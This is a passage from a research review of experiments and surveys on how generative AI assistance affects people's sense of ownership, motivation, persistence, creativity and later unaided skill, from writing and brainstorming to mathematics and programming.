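Enjoyment and satisfaction went the other way at first, with people who copied rating them up to 29% higher than people who wrote alone. When the copiers then had to write for themselves, their satisfaction with the result fell to 21% below that of people who had written alone both times. Drafting first protected people against this drop. It is unlikely that participants were simply expressing a low opinion of AI, which was a serious worry with the recall studies, because they would not then have rated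 copying its text as more enjoyable.

The reassuring result for people who drafted first is imprecise, because with about 90 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.3 SD to either side of the estimate. Drafting first and then using AI could therefore lower people's sense of meaning more than four times as much as the AI label did in the slogan experiment, and this study might not have detected it.

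*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports a similar loss in a larger sample. Among 408 participants, doing a task with AI lowered both perceived meaning and ownership compared with doing it manually. The loss was smaller among people who were highly satisfied with their jobs. Job satisfaction can't be randomly assigned, so something else about those people, such as having more say over their work, may explain the difference.

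### The next task without AI

Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people go back to working without AI on a larger scale, in four experiments with more than 3,500 participants. People did a common office task, such as brainstorming or writing a Facebook post, a performance review or an email, with or without generative AI. They then did a different task without AI. The researchers describe the results in an article for managers, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*.

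AI improved the first piece of work. Performance reviews written with it were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails were warmer. On the next task, done without AI, people who had used it reported intrinsic motivation 11% lower on average and boredom 20% higher, while ratings from people who had worked without AI from the start stayed roughly steady. A fall of 11% from a rating of about 5 would be roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, which is noticeable but not dramatic, though Fortune (2025) called the results "a major hit" to people's desire to work without AI.

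Wu and colleagues also asked about people's sense of control, the feeling of being the main agent of their work, which is close to sense of agency. It fell while people used AI and recovered when they went back to working alone. So on the second task, people felt more in control but less motivated.

This is hard to reconcile with self-determination theory, according to which having a say in what one does is a source of intrinsic motivation. If people lost motivation because they lost control, regaining control should have restored their motivation. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that AI takes over the most mentally demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it stimulating, and that people notice the contrast when they return to solo work. But the solo task still had its demanding parts, so if this explanation were right, people should have found it more stimulating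 than the task they did with AI.

A simpler explanation is that any task feels like a chore right after an easier version of it. In that case, AI matters only because it made the first task easy, and a good template might have done the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison group whose first task was equally easy but involved no AI. The distinction matters in the long run because a feeling of contrast should fade after a break, whereas a lasting change in how people regard their own thinking would not.

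Employees who switch between AI-assisted and unaided tasks all day would experience this contrast repeatedly. An experiment with two tasks cannot show whether they would get used to it.

### Experiments in which people enjoyed AI's help

In one of the earliest studies of satisfaction, Noy and Zhang (2023) found that professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks were more satisfied than those who worked without it, although the gain had faded within two weeks. The losses that Lee and colleagues measured within half an hour might also fade that quickly.

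Undergraduates also reported enjoying learning more with AI in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). They studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, and they did better on a test afterwards. AI seems to have relieved these students of work they liked less and left them more time to find things out. If AI wrote the slogans for a marketing employee who enjoys inventing them and dislikes checking them, that employee would lose the work they enjoy and spend more time on the work they dislike.

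*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) found that the same people can feel better while feeling less ownership. The study asked 401 people to write about things they were grateful for, either as a private reflection or as a letter to somebody. For some participants, the AI suggested how the text might continue when they stopped typing for about a second, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. One participant who had started a letter to "Baba" got the suggestion "thank you for always being there for me". For others, the AI offered only questions to think about, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby.

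Most measures of well-being improved in every group. People who got ready-made words had larger gains in positive mood and found the system easier to use, but people who got questions felt more strongly that the text was their own. Among people who got ready-made words, those who accepted more of them liked the system better but felt less ownership and control. Everyone had AI help, so the experiment cannot show whether either design was better for people than writing without AI.

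People can also regain some feeling of ownership without doing more of the work. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that ownership was about 1 point lower on a seven-point scale when people wrote proposals with AI suggestions, and about 0.85 points lower when they wrote cover letters with an AI coach, than when they wrote emails unaided. Part of that gap may come from the kind of document, since a cover letter is more formulaic than an email. In the cleaner comparison, among the assisted texts, ownership rose by about 0.43 points when the AI imitated a sample of the person's earlier writing. People felt more like the author because the suggestions sounded like them. An employer could use such a feature to make staff feel better about AI-written text without giving them a larger part in writing it.

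### Whether the first draft is what matters

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that who makes the first draft matters more than whether AI is involved. Several other experiments support a looser version of this rule.

The closest test of whether it matters when people start using AI is in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 60 people had to think of at least three ideas in support of a health claim, for example that urine does not help a jellyfish sting. Half could use AI from the start, and the others could use it only after coming up with three ideas of their own. On seven-point scales, people who started alone reported more ownership (4.99 against 3.97), more autonomy (4.40 against 3.42) and more creative self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to have good new ideas (5.30 against 4.63).

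Part of the gap in confidence existed before the task, when people about to start alone scored 5.36 and those about to start with AI scored 5.09. Over the task, confidence fell by 0.47 points among people who had AI from the start and by 0.06 among those who started alone. The timing of AI access therefore seems to account for about 0.4 of the 0.67 points. With 30 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.5 SD to be significant, so the winner's curse, in which significant results overstate the true effect, is a particular concern here.

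Qin and colleagues also counted ideas, a rough measure of effort beyond the required minimum of three. People who had AI from the start submitted 3.9 ideas on average, and people who started alone submitted 5.6. The interval for this difference just includes zero. Although both groups could easily ask the AI for more ideas, those who had it from the start seem to have made less effort. One of them wrote, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all."

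People feel less ownership of an idea they came up with themselves if an AI then rewrites it. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), 486 people thought of new uses for car sensors and then refined their ideas. For some, the AI rewrote the idea. For others, it asked questions or gave tips and left the rewriting to them. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and another had no AI. Rewriting by the AI raised the quality of the ideas substantially but lowered people's ownership of them and made the ideas more alike. Questions and tips also raised quality, without those losses. A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on product ideas, confirmed the findings. Everyone started with their own idea, so the order of work cannot explain the difference in ownership.

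People also don't seem to need to write the first draft themselves. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. On the second day, one group could only approve or reject what the AI produced at each stage, and was told not to add ideas. Another group worked out the idea and outline alone and left the drafting and editing to the AI. A third worked with the AI from beginning to end.

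Students who could only approve gave lower ratings for satisfaction and flexibility and expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". Their stories were also worse. The change in quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale for them than for students who worked with the AI throughout. The other two groups did about equally well, although the AI wrote the draft in one of them. The evidence on satisfaction is somewhat weaker than the evidence on quality. Perceived flexibility clearly fell among the approvers, from 5.10 to 4.31, but the difference between the groups' changes is not distinguishable from zero.

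The table sets out who did what in the experiments with clearly separate stages.

| Study and arrangement | Idea | First version | Revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, copying | AI | AI | Nobody | Less ownership, self-efficacy and meaning |
| Lee and colleagues, drafting first | Person | Person | Person with AI | About the same as writing alone |
| Maier and colleagues, AI rewrites | Person | Person | AI | Less ownership |
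| Maier and colleagues, AI asks or advises | Person | Person | Person | Ownership preserved |
| Hosanagar and Ahn, approving only | AI | AI | AI | Less satisfaction and pride |
| Hosanagar and Ahn, own outline | Person | AI | AI | More satisfaction and pride |
| Hosanagar and Ahn, working together | Both | Both | Both | More satisfaction and pride |

Who wrote the first version does not separate the good results from the bad. People who wrote it themselves lost their sense of ownership when the AI rewrote it, while people whose AI wrote it from their outline were content. A better guess is that people feel a piece is theirs if they can still recognise their own decisions in the finished version. An outline for a 1,000-word story survives the drafting because the plot is still the student's. An idea for using a car sensor is so short that a rewrite may replace most of it. Drafting first helps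 people put many of their own decisions into a piece, but those decisions may not survive a rewrite.

This interpretation rests on three experiments that measured somewhat different feelings in different tasks, and none was designed to test it. A direct test would vary whether the person or AI writes the first draft and whether the person or AI makes the final revision, covering all four combinations. If the first draft matters most, ownership should depend mainly on who wrote it, whoever revised it. If recognisable decisions matter most, handing the revision to AI should reduce ownership most when the person wrote the draft, because only then can the revision erase that person's decisions.

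In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) paid 302 people to write an argumentative essay within 30 minutes with a chatbot, and required them to rate their confidence (self-efficacy) after each exchange with it. Confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points per exchange on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the nearly five exchanges people had on average. But confidence stayed about level throughout for 57% of people, ended at least two points lower than it began for 27%, and ended at least two points higher for 4%.

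People whose confidence fell asked the chatbot to edit their text more often than people whose confidence stayed stable. Those who lost confidence and then regained it asked for feedback more often than those who never regained it. This fits the idea that asking for feedback harms confidence less than asking for edits, but the chatbot may not have caused the changes in confidence. People whose essays are going badly have more reason to ask for edits. The study also had no group without AI, and working on an exam question for half an hour may lower anyone's confidence.

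Park and colleagues found that confidence fell less among people who trusted the AI more. This goes against the explanation that people lose confidence because the AI impresses them, since those who trust it most should then lose the most.

### Trained people and beginners

People skilled at a creative task presumably have more to lose to an AI than people who can't do it. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) tested this with 162 students in China, who had 20 minutes to make a 30-second piece of music on a cyberpunk theme. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and half had two years or less. The experiment randomly varied how much the AI did, and everyone used the same music software.

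The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Ownership, beginners | Ownership, trained | Sense of agency, beginners | Sense of agency, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested chords or short continuations | 4.92 | 5.23 | 4.96 | 5.18 |
| Made motifs, rhythms or phrases to build on | 4.57 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| Made the whole piece, with one small edit allowed | 4.03 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.45 |

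Both groups felt less ownership and agency as the AI did more. From the top row to the bottom, ownership fell by 1.41 points among trained students and 0.89 among beginners, and sense of agency fell by 1.73 and 1.04. More than half of the trained students' extra fall in ownership comes from the top row, where they started higher. In the bottom row, the gaps between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. So trained students may mainly have had more ownership to lose, and it is less certain that they ended up feeling worse than beginners. The trained students were also university students who had taken music lessons, and professional musicians, whose income is at stake, might react more strongly.

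Hosanagar and Ahn found a similar pattern in the quality of the work. Students who had written the better stories without AI did worse when they could only approve the AI's output than when they kept control of the idea and outline. Weaker writers improved most over their first story in all three groups, but part of that improvement is probably due to chance, since unusually low ratings tend to rise the next time.

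Experienced people may also base their sense of ownership on different things. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of AI systems for co-writing, people who did not write professionally tended to feel much stronger ownership of a text when the AI was expanding on their own ideas. Professional creative writers put more weight on style and the words themselves. If that holds generally, an amateur who supplies the outline and lets AI draft might feel that the result is theirs, while a novelist who does the same might feel that the book belongs to someone else. One of the students who wrote their own outline in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment complained that the result "just didn't have my voice".

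### A working arrangement and its weak points

Suppose a charity wants its staff to write fundraising letters with AI without losing their attachment to the work. On this evidence, an employee would first choose the letter's audience, request and story, and write at least a rough draft. The AI would then ask questions or point out weak passages, and the employee would revise. For routine texts, such as donation receipts, AI could do the writing and a person could check it. Hosanagar and Ahn think that approving AI's work may suit repetitive tasks that give people little satisfaction anyway.

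In their American Association for Physician Leadership article, Wu and colleagues instead advise managers to use AI's output as a starting point, for instance by letting it outline a performance review that the manager then fills in. This leaves the structure to the AI, whereas the students who wrote their own outlines decided it themselves. The article's scheduling advice fits better with the other experiments. It recommends doing demanding work alone at the start of the day and using AI later, so that less unaided work comes right after AI-assisted work.

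In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who had to start alone took about 24% longer on the task (711 seconds versus 575). In the story experiment, total time was similar however students divided the work with the AI. The experiments conflict on quality. Maier and colleagues found that AI rewriting produced substantially better ideas, while Hosanagar and Ahn found that stories were worse when AI did everything. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old when the results came out, and a better model might have written better stories with no human help. If so, the case for keeping people involved would depend more on how they feel about the work and less on how good it is.

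The evidence on feelings comes almost entirely from people's own ratings, given within minutes of tasks that lasted about half an hour. The story experiment ran over two days, but its students used AI on only one of them. Many participants were Prolific volunteers, who know they will never see the text again, and others were students earning course credit. A person who writes the same newsletter every month for readers she knows might mind giving up the writing far more than these participants did, or by the second year she might be glad not to do it. An experiment with a single assisted task cannot show which would happen.

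Ratings of motivation are also a weak guide to how much effort people choose to make. Adding an optional task after the AI-assisted one, like the last question in the slogan experiment, would show whether the bored people Wu and colleagues describe do less work, or do just as much and enjoy it less.

The hardest problem with asking employees to draft before using AI may be that they would not choose to do it. Lee and colleagues told people whether to copy the AI's version or draft first, and those who copied enjoyed the task more at the time. Someone with six letters to finish before lunch has an immediate reason to paste in the AI's version, while the benefits of drafting first measured so far are a little more confidence and a sense that the letter is their own.

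## People's own thinking and skill after AI has helped

A little more confidence and a sense of ownership would be weak reasons to write a first draft by hand unless using AI also weakened people's abilities. That could happen if people who lose interest in a kind of work practise it less. Researchers have looked for a loss of ability by comparing the ideas of people who have and have not seen AI's suggestions, and by testing what people can do alone after AI is taken away.

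### AI's ideas and the variety of human ideas

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), 844 volunteers were asked for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a bottle. Before suggesting a use, each person ranked some example ideas. In the comparison condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many came from GPT-3.5, with or without an AI label. Each new idea became an example for later participants in the same condition, so the researchers could track how a group's ideas developed.

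Software trained on human ratings scored how original each idea was, and the AI examples made no detectable difference to the scores. But groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas. A sample of ideas from such a group would be more varied than one from the comparison group about 65% of the time with the label and 63% without it.

The AI label had no main effect on any of these outcomes. It did make people who rated themselves as less creative borrow less from the AI ideas, while people who thought themselves very creative borrowed about as much with or without the label. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI label should bother self-described creative people most, although the experiment measured borrowing, not willingness to contribute. The instructions told all participants that some examples came from ChatGPT, so people who saw no label could still guess which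 ones did. Because the task required one idea per object, the experiment could not have detected a drop in voluntary effort like the one in the slogan experiment.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, seem to contradict this on both quality and variety. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who did not know about the AI, rated the stories. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how well a story suited its audience and how publishable it seemed) than stories written alone. Nearly all the gain went to people who had done badly on an earlier test of verbal creativity. Writers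 did not rate their own stories higher when they could use AI.

The stories written with access to AI were also more alike. On a computer measure of similarity, the increase was about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories.

The two results on variety are compatible because the comparison groups read different things. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, people without AI examples read one another's ideas, which grew more alike as the chain went on. AI examples came from outside the group and slowed this convergence. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers read nothing that would make their stories more alike, whereas the others started from ideas produced by a single model. In both experiments, people probably drifted towards what they had just read. AI suggestions might therefore add variety to the work of a team that already shares all its ideas, but reduce it among a hundred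 freelancers who would otherwise write alone and who all start from the same chatbot.

The difference in quality is harder to explain because the studies differed in many other ways. GPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, the story writers asked for help when they wanted it, and a good opening idea can improve a whole story more than it can improve a one-line use for a tyre. An experiment that used one task and one model, and compared AI ideas with other people's ideas and with no ideas, would settle most of this.

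Hosanagar and Ahn used software to sort their students' stories into genres. The average story mixed 3.45 genres when students wrote without AI and 4.07 when they could only approve what ChatGPT produced. But when the AI did more of the creative work, stories drew less on personal experience and more on fantasy, crime and science fiction. So the average story was more varied, while the collection moved towards the same popular genres.

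### Creative thinking after the AI has gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that ended with an unaided test. In the first, 460 people listed unusual uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. For each object, one group had no help, another saw seven ready-made ideas from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven general strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played a video game for a minute as a distraction and listed uses for a fourth object without help.

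On that last object, people who had seen ready-made ideas were about as original as people who had never had AI help. People who had seen strategies were less original, and their ideas were more alike. All three groups produced about the same number of ideas, so the people who had AI help don't seem to have tried less hard.

In the second experiment, 640 people solved puzzles in which one word connects three others ("book" goes with *shelf*, *log* and *worm*). GPT-4o gave some of them the answer. It gave others lists of words associated with each of the three and encouraged them to find the link themselves. A third group worked alone. On two later puzzles without help, people who had received the lists were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had worked alone (interval 2.7 to 18.6). The accuracy of people who had received the answers did not differ detectably from that of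 people who had worked alone. People who received the lists also lowered their opinion of their own creativity more than twice as much as those who worked alone.

Kumar and colleagues warn that AI assistance in general may weaken independent creativity, but in their data only the coaching did detectable harm. They suspect this was because the coaching text was longer and more tiring to read under time pressure. The coaching was also a fixed block of advice, and participants couldn't ask questions about it, so the experiments are weak evidence against a human or AI coach who responds to what the learner is doing.

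### Learning mathematics and programming

Adults' creative thinking probably changes little within ten minutes, with or without AI help. School mathematics is a better place to look for harm, because students are supposed to improve from one lesson to the next. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

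KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports on three groups of students. One practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would answer anything, one with a tutoring version that gave hints, which teachers had helped to prepare, instead of solutions, and one without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did no better or worse on the test than those without AI.

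These percentages are relative to the group without AI, so they are not percentage points. Students with the tutor were more than twice as successful in practice as students who worked alone, but they learned no more. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises education research for confusing performance with learning, citing a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure learning but reported a large gain in academic performance.

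Adults face a similar problem when they have to learn something new at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python software library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives 17%. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.74 SD, but with only 26 people in each group, the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the harm could have been modest or very large. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent as long as eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

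The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had more practice at it. In the screen recordings, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, so ratings of enjoyment like those in the previous section are a poor guide to what people have learned.

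### Giving up sooner

None of these trials shows directly that lower motivation hurt people's performance. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it measured how often people gave up. In three experiments, 1,222 American online participants solved a series of problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay, so working on a problem was close to voluntary.

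In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with AI could meet that requirement by asking for the answers. This removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the comparison group, so many of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group but were removed from the comparison group.

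Liu and colleagues recognised this and repeated the experiment with 667 people, using a short test before anyone had AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for people who had used AI, 77% for those who had not) but was still significant. The gap in skipped problems shrank from 9 points to 3 and was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension with 201 people, those who had used AI answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for those who had not, and skipped 8% compared with 1%. The second experiment is probably the best single guide to the size of the effect, because the third had a smaller sample and is more likely to overstate it.

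Some of the harm could come from giving up, since a skipped problem is also an unsolved one. In all three experiments, the gap between the groups in problems skipped was about half the gap in problems solved. Lower persistence would therefore explain about half of the loss if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, but it probably explains less, because people tend to skip the problems they find hard. The rest of the loss came from wrong answers, which suggests that the comparison group had also improved through practice, having worked through all the earlier problems themselves.

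The loss of persistence resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that people reported less motivation and more boredom when they went back to working without AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work feels slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the participants took the final test immediately after losing the AI, and brief annoyance at losing it would produce the same result. The experiments did not test whether people would still give up sooner the next day.

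Secret use of AI is another problem for online studies. Shen and Tamkin told some people to work without AI, but about a third used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings, and Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms. Liu and colleagues also asked their participants not to use AI. If some of the comparison group used it anyway, their scores were too high and the harm looks larger than it is, but if people who had just lost the assistant opened another one, the harm looks smaller than it is.

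### Trials in which people kept a benefit

People do not always do worse after AI help. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain technology and write an essay, and half could use GPT-4o. The AI group reported enjoying learning more, and on a test without AI straight afterwards it answered 7.2 percentage points more questions correctly (0.28 SD). A week later, both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), and graders also rated its unaided essays higher.

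The result after a week is only borderline significant, with an interval from about zero to 0.4 SD. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and excluding the rule-breakers lowers the immediate gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on the method of identifying them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, which staff supervised.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults with less education kept a modest part of their gain from AI on a follow-up exercise without it. Prior AI use did not harm either the more or the less educated group, but the follow-up measured only short-run performance. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial by Autor and others in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This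 suggests that more experienced people learn more from watching a machine do their job, but one comparison among lawyers is weak evidence.

Meta-analyses also give a mixed picture. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect on learning across 14 other studies at 0.19 SD in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They note that many studies in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate the benefit of an ordinary chatbot. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of students learning to program. Students taught with AI did 0.76 SD better than the others when they could use it in the exam. When the exam barred AI, the difference was −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. On average, learning to program with AI has neither clearly helped nor clearly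 harmed what students can do alone, but the interval is wide enough to include a fair-sized effect in either direction.

The table compares each AI group with a group that never had AI.

| Study | Task and model | Kind of help | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Unusual uses, GPT-4o | Ready-made ideas | No detectable difference |
| Kumar and colleagues | Unusual uses, GPT-4o | General strategies | Less original, ideas more alike |
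| Kumar and colleagues | Word puzzles, GPT-4o | Answers | No detectable difference |
| Kumar and colleagues | Word puzzles, GPT-4o | Associated words | Down 10.6 percentage points |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics, GPT-4 | Anything students asked for | Down 17%, relative |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics, GPT-4 | Hints | No difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library, GPT-4o | Anything programmers asked for | Down about 15 percentage points |
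| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions, GPT-5 | Anything people asked for | Down 6 percentage points |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading, GPT-5 | Anything people asked for | Down 13 percentage points |
| Contractor and Reyes | Unfamiliar topic, GPT-4o | Anything students asked for | Up 7.2 percentage points at once, 3.9 after a week |

### Answers, hints and explanations

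A natural reading of these results is that AI harms people's own thinking and skill when it gives answers but not when it gives hints. The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence for this because it randomly assigned the kind of help people got. The other supporting evidence compares people who chose to use the same AI in different ways.

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mostly asked for answers. Working alone on the final problems, they solved 65%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. People who had AI but said they never used it solved 89%, probably because those who were good at fractions had no need to ask. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and could easily have missed differences in skill.

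Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of their programmers with AI into six patterns of use. Those who had the AI write everything, drifted into doing so, or kept asking it to fix their code had group averages between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood had group averages between 65% and 86%. The groups are small, with twelve people in each half and only two in the group with the highest average. Those two had the AI write their code, as the lowest scorers often did, but then kept asking questions. Retyping the AI's code by hand brought no noticeable benefit over pasting it.

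Results were similar in the essay experiment. Most students who used AI had it explain things, and they were still ahead of the group without AI a week later. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage when they wrote alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so this is weak evidence that asking made them worse.

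The word-puzzle experiment does not fit the rule, because the hints there did more harm than the answers. This may have happened because the important part of solving such a puzzle is thinking of words that go with *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, and the AI's hints supplied those words. People who saw the answer also skipped that step, but they had to wait out the rest of the minute and could use it to see how "book" fitted all three words. This is a guess, and the experiment did not test it. If it is right, the effect of AI help depends on whether the learner still does the thinking that the later test requires.

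People's goals may matter as much as the kind of help they get. The undergraduates knew they were supposed to learn a topic and would be tested on it, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a cash lottery. The programmers were paid a flat $150 and told to finish as fast as they could, and the people solving fractions were paid the same whether they were right or wrong. People with a reason to learn may ask an assistant to explain, while people who only want to finish may ask for the answer. None of these trials randomly varied whether people had a reason to learn, though a trial could easily do so by telling half the participants about the test in advance.

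In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers had to ask their assistant for everything it did. Shen and Tamkin expect people to understand even less when they use tools that carry out a whole programming task on their own, because those tools require less participation. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no detectable difference in results between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because coursework rarely needs the stronger model. That comparison does not cover software that removes the need to ask questions.

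### Not learning a skill and losing one

Most of these trials did not measure deskilling. The Turkish students and the programmers were learning new material, and some of them learned less than they could have, but nobody forgot what they already knew. The fractions experiment comes closer to measuring it, because adults had learned fractions at school, but thirteen minutes with a chatbot cannot have made them forget how to subtract fractions. They lost some willingness to continue and the benefit of a warm-up.

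A new marketing employee who hands slogan-writing to AI may never become good at it, and an experienced one may slowly get worse. This decline takes months or years to show up, and researchers have begun to look for it in the records of people such as doctors.

The longer studies of learning are less conclusive than the short trials because they don't randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platover the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems by how easily students can hand them to a chatbot and whether anyone supervises the students. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them, but other changes in schools over those years could have affected some kinds of problem more than others. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*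 (2026) cites a four-week study by Rani and others in which people judged claims with AI's help. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined from week to week, but no group worked without AI over the same period, so people may have grown tired of the task.

### From an AI label to a lost skill

The people in these trials used AI, so the results do not show that an AI label erodes anyone's skill. For a label to do that, several effects would each have to lead to the next, and researchers have tested only some of them.

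| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An AI label lowers voluntary effort | Tested, with conflicting results: fewer slogans, but more offers to write a story |
| The effect lasts as people see such labels repeatedly | Not tested |
| People who make less voluntary effort get less practice overall | Not tested |
| Less practice leaves people less skilled | Tested only where AI did the practice for people, with harm in some trials and not in others |
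| An AI label leaves people less skilled | Not tested |

The second and third steps are the weakest. Suppose that someone is invited to suggest a slogan every week for a year, and that the AI label lowers the chance of a reply by 3.4 percentage points each time, as it did in the pooled slogan results. The person would write about twelve or thirteen slogans instead of about fourteen. It is hard to believe that missing one or two would make anyone noticeably worse at writing slogans. If the same person wrote a slogan every week at work and then let AI write them all, they would write 52 fewer in a year. Any harm to skill from using AI in this way should therefore be far larger than harm from the label, unless the label's effect grows with repetition.

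Crediting work to AI might also increase people's effort. Reich and Teeny's participants felt more capable after reading a story credited to AI, and more of them offered to write one. If that confidence lasted, an AI label would lead people to practice more. The participants did not write better cartoon captions, however, so any improvement in skill would have to come from the extra practice.

Studies of AI use can't show whether crediting help to AI affects how people later perform on their own, because they change two things at once. When Liu and colleagues gave people an assistant, those people got answers and also knew that a machine had produced them, and either could have caused their loss of persistence. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone identical help, tell half of them it came from AI and the other half that it came from a human expert, and then test everyone alone.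 If the two groups did equally well, the help itself would be responsible for any skill they had lost. If the group told it was AI did worse, their belief about the source would matter too.

Ashkinaze and colleagues varied the label on the example ideas independently of the ideas themselves, and found no main effect on how creative people's own ideas were. They did not then test people without the examples. The word-puzzle and unusual-uses experiments did test people unaided, but did not vary who got the credit. A new experiment could combine the two designs and add a second test a week later. It would need no new methods, but probably a few thousand participants, because the slogan experiment suggests that any effect of the label alone would be small.

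## What surveys and workplace records show

The experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had set, and few followed anyone for more than a week or two. Surveys and workplace records cover real jobs, sometimes over years, but the people in them were not randomly assigned to use AI. AI users tend to be managers and professionals with more education, and employers who introduce AI often change other things at the same time. Differences between users and non-users may therefore have existed before anyone used AI, or may come from those other changes.

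### How much people use AI at work

Just over half of American employees use AI at work, but most of them don't use it often. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% used it at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. The share of users was similar in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, a study of employed Americans surveyed in 2026, where 48.3% used AI for no work tasks and a little over a fifth used it for five or more.

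The share of working hours spent using AI is a better guide to how far it has changed work than the share of workers who use it. Nikolova and colleagues cite estimates by Bick and others that 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. They used it for 5.2% of all working hours in the United States and between 1.5% and 2.8% in the European countries surveyed. If American users worked about as many hours as everyone else, they spent about 12% of their working time using AI, or nearly five hours of a 40-hour week.

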